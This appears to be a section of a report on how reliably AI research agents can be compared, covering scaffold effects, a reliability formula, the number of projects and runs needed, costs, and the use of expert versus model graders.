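Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the failures. The team compared running times with scores using Somers' D, which is 1 if longer runs always score higher and −1 if they always score lower. When different agents did the same project, it averaged −0.31 for integrity criteria and −0.32 for the others, mainly because the slowest agents were among the weakest. When the same agent did different projects, it was −0.02 and −0.06, too close to zero to suggest any relationship. Harder projects may take longer, though, so this doesn't show that extra time on a given project wouldn't help.

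### The same model in different software

Most of the models in *Into the Unknown* ran in their own developers' scaffolds, so the results are for the model and scaffold together. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that a software check for finished work failed to run for some of the Claude-based agents much more often than for others, so a lower score could partly reflect the software. Kirgis and colleagues tried a second scaffold, but on only one project and with a different model.

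Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much scaffolds matter by applying the statistical method from the school study to 22 agent benchmarks. In slightly simplified notation, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MP}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{nk}}$$

for $n$ projects and $k$ scaffolds. Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MP}^2$ is how much models differ in which projects suit them, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them, and $\sigma_e^2$ is everything else, including luck. More projects shrink the second and fourth terms in the denominator but leave the third untouched.

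Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models inside them. Adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Comparing models therefore requires several scaffolds, although one is enough for comparing complete systems.

Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their results come mostly from tasks with right or wrong outcomes, such as fixing software, and each of the nine main benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the exact figures may not apply to open research. Still, projects from several fields would probably give a more reliable general ranking than the same number from one.

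### What a dependable comparison would need

Nobody has measured these sources of variation for whole research projects, so any estimate has to borrow them. Suppose projects are as uneven for models as science tasks were for the pupils, which makes $\sigma_{MP}^2$ about 5.7 times $\sigma_M^2$. Suppose also that $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is half of $\sigma_M^2$, which is a fairly favourable assumption given what Hardy and colleagues found. Ignoring the last term, the number of projects needed for a reliability of 0.80 is:

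| Scaffolds per model | Projects, each run in every scaffold |
|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible (the limit is 0.67) |
| 2 | Impossible (0.80 is the limit itself) |
| 3 | 68 |
| 4 | 46 |
| 5 | 38 |
| 10 | 29 |

With four scaffolds, that means 46 projects and 184 runs per model. If half of the unevenness between projects were luck within a run, the extra scaffolds would average some of it out, and 29 projects would be enough. Testers should repeat a few runs exactly to find out how much is luck. *Into the Unknown* uses 15 projects in one scaffold, well short of what is needed to rank models.

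The price of the runs depends on how ambitious they are. ResearchArena's papers cost about $9 each, so 184 would cost around $1,700. At the shadow evaluations' limit of $3,000 in model credits per run, 184 runs would cost up to $552,000 per model, plus the computing for the experiments.

Expert graders are harder to supply. If two experts each spent two days on every one of the 184 papers, grading one model would take 736 working days, or about three years of one person's work. Automatic judging is far quicker. The 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to grade, or about 28 minutes each. Random disagreements between graders mostly cancel out over many projects, but a lenient judge will be lenient on every paper, and grading more papers won't correct that.

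A reasonable compromise would be to have two model judges from different companies grade every paper, and two independent experts grade a random sample of about 50 with the code and logs. If a judge agreed with the experts on 90% of the sample, the testers would know its true rate of agreement to within about eight percentage points. They could use the experts' verdicts to correct the pass rates, and use how often the two experts disagreed to estimate how much agreement was possible. The sample should also include some good human papers.

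Finding the projects may be the hardest part. The testers would need 46 scientists, or fewer with several ideas each, to give up unpublished research questions and write down in advance what would count as an answer. Once somebody publishes the answers, the testers will need new questions.
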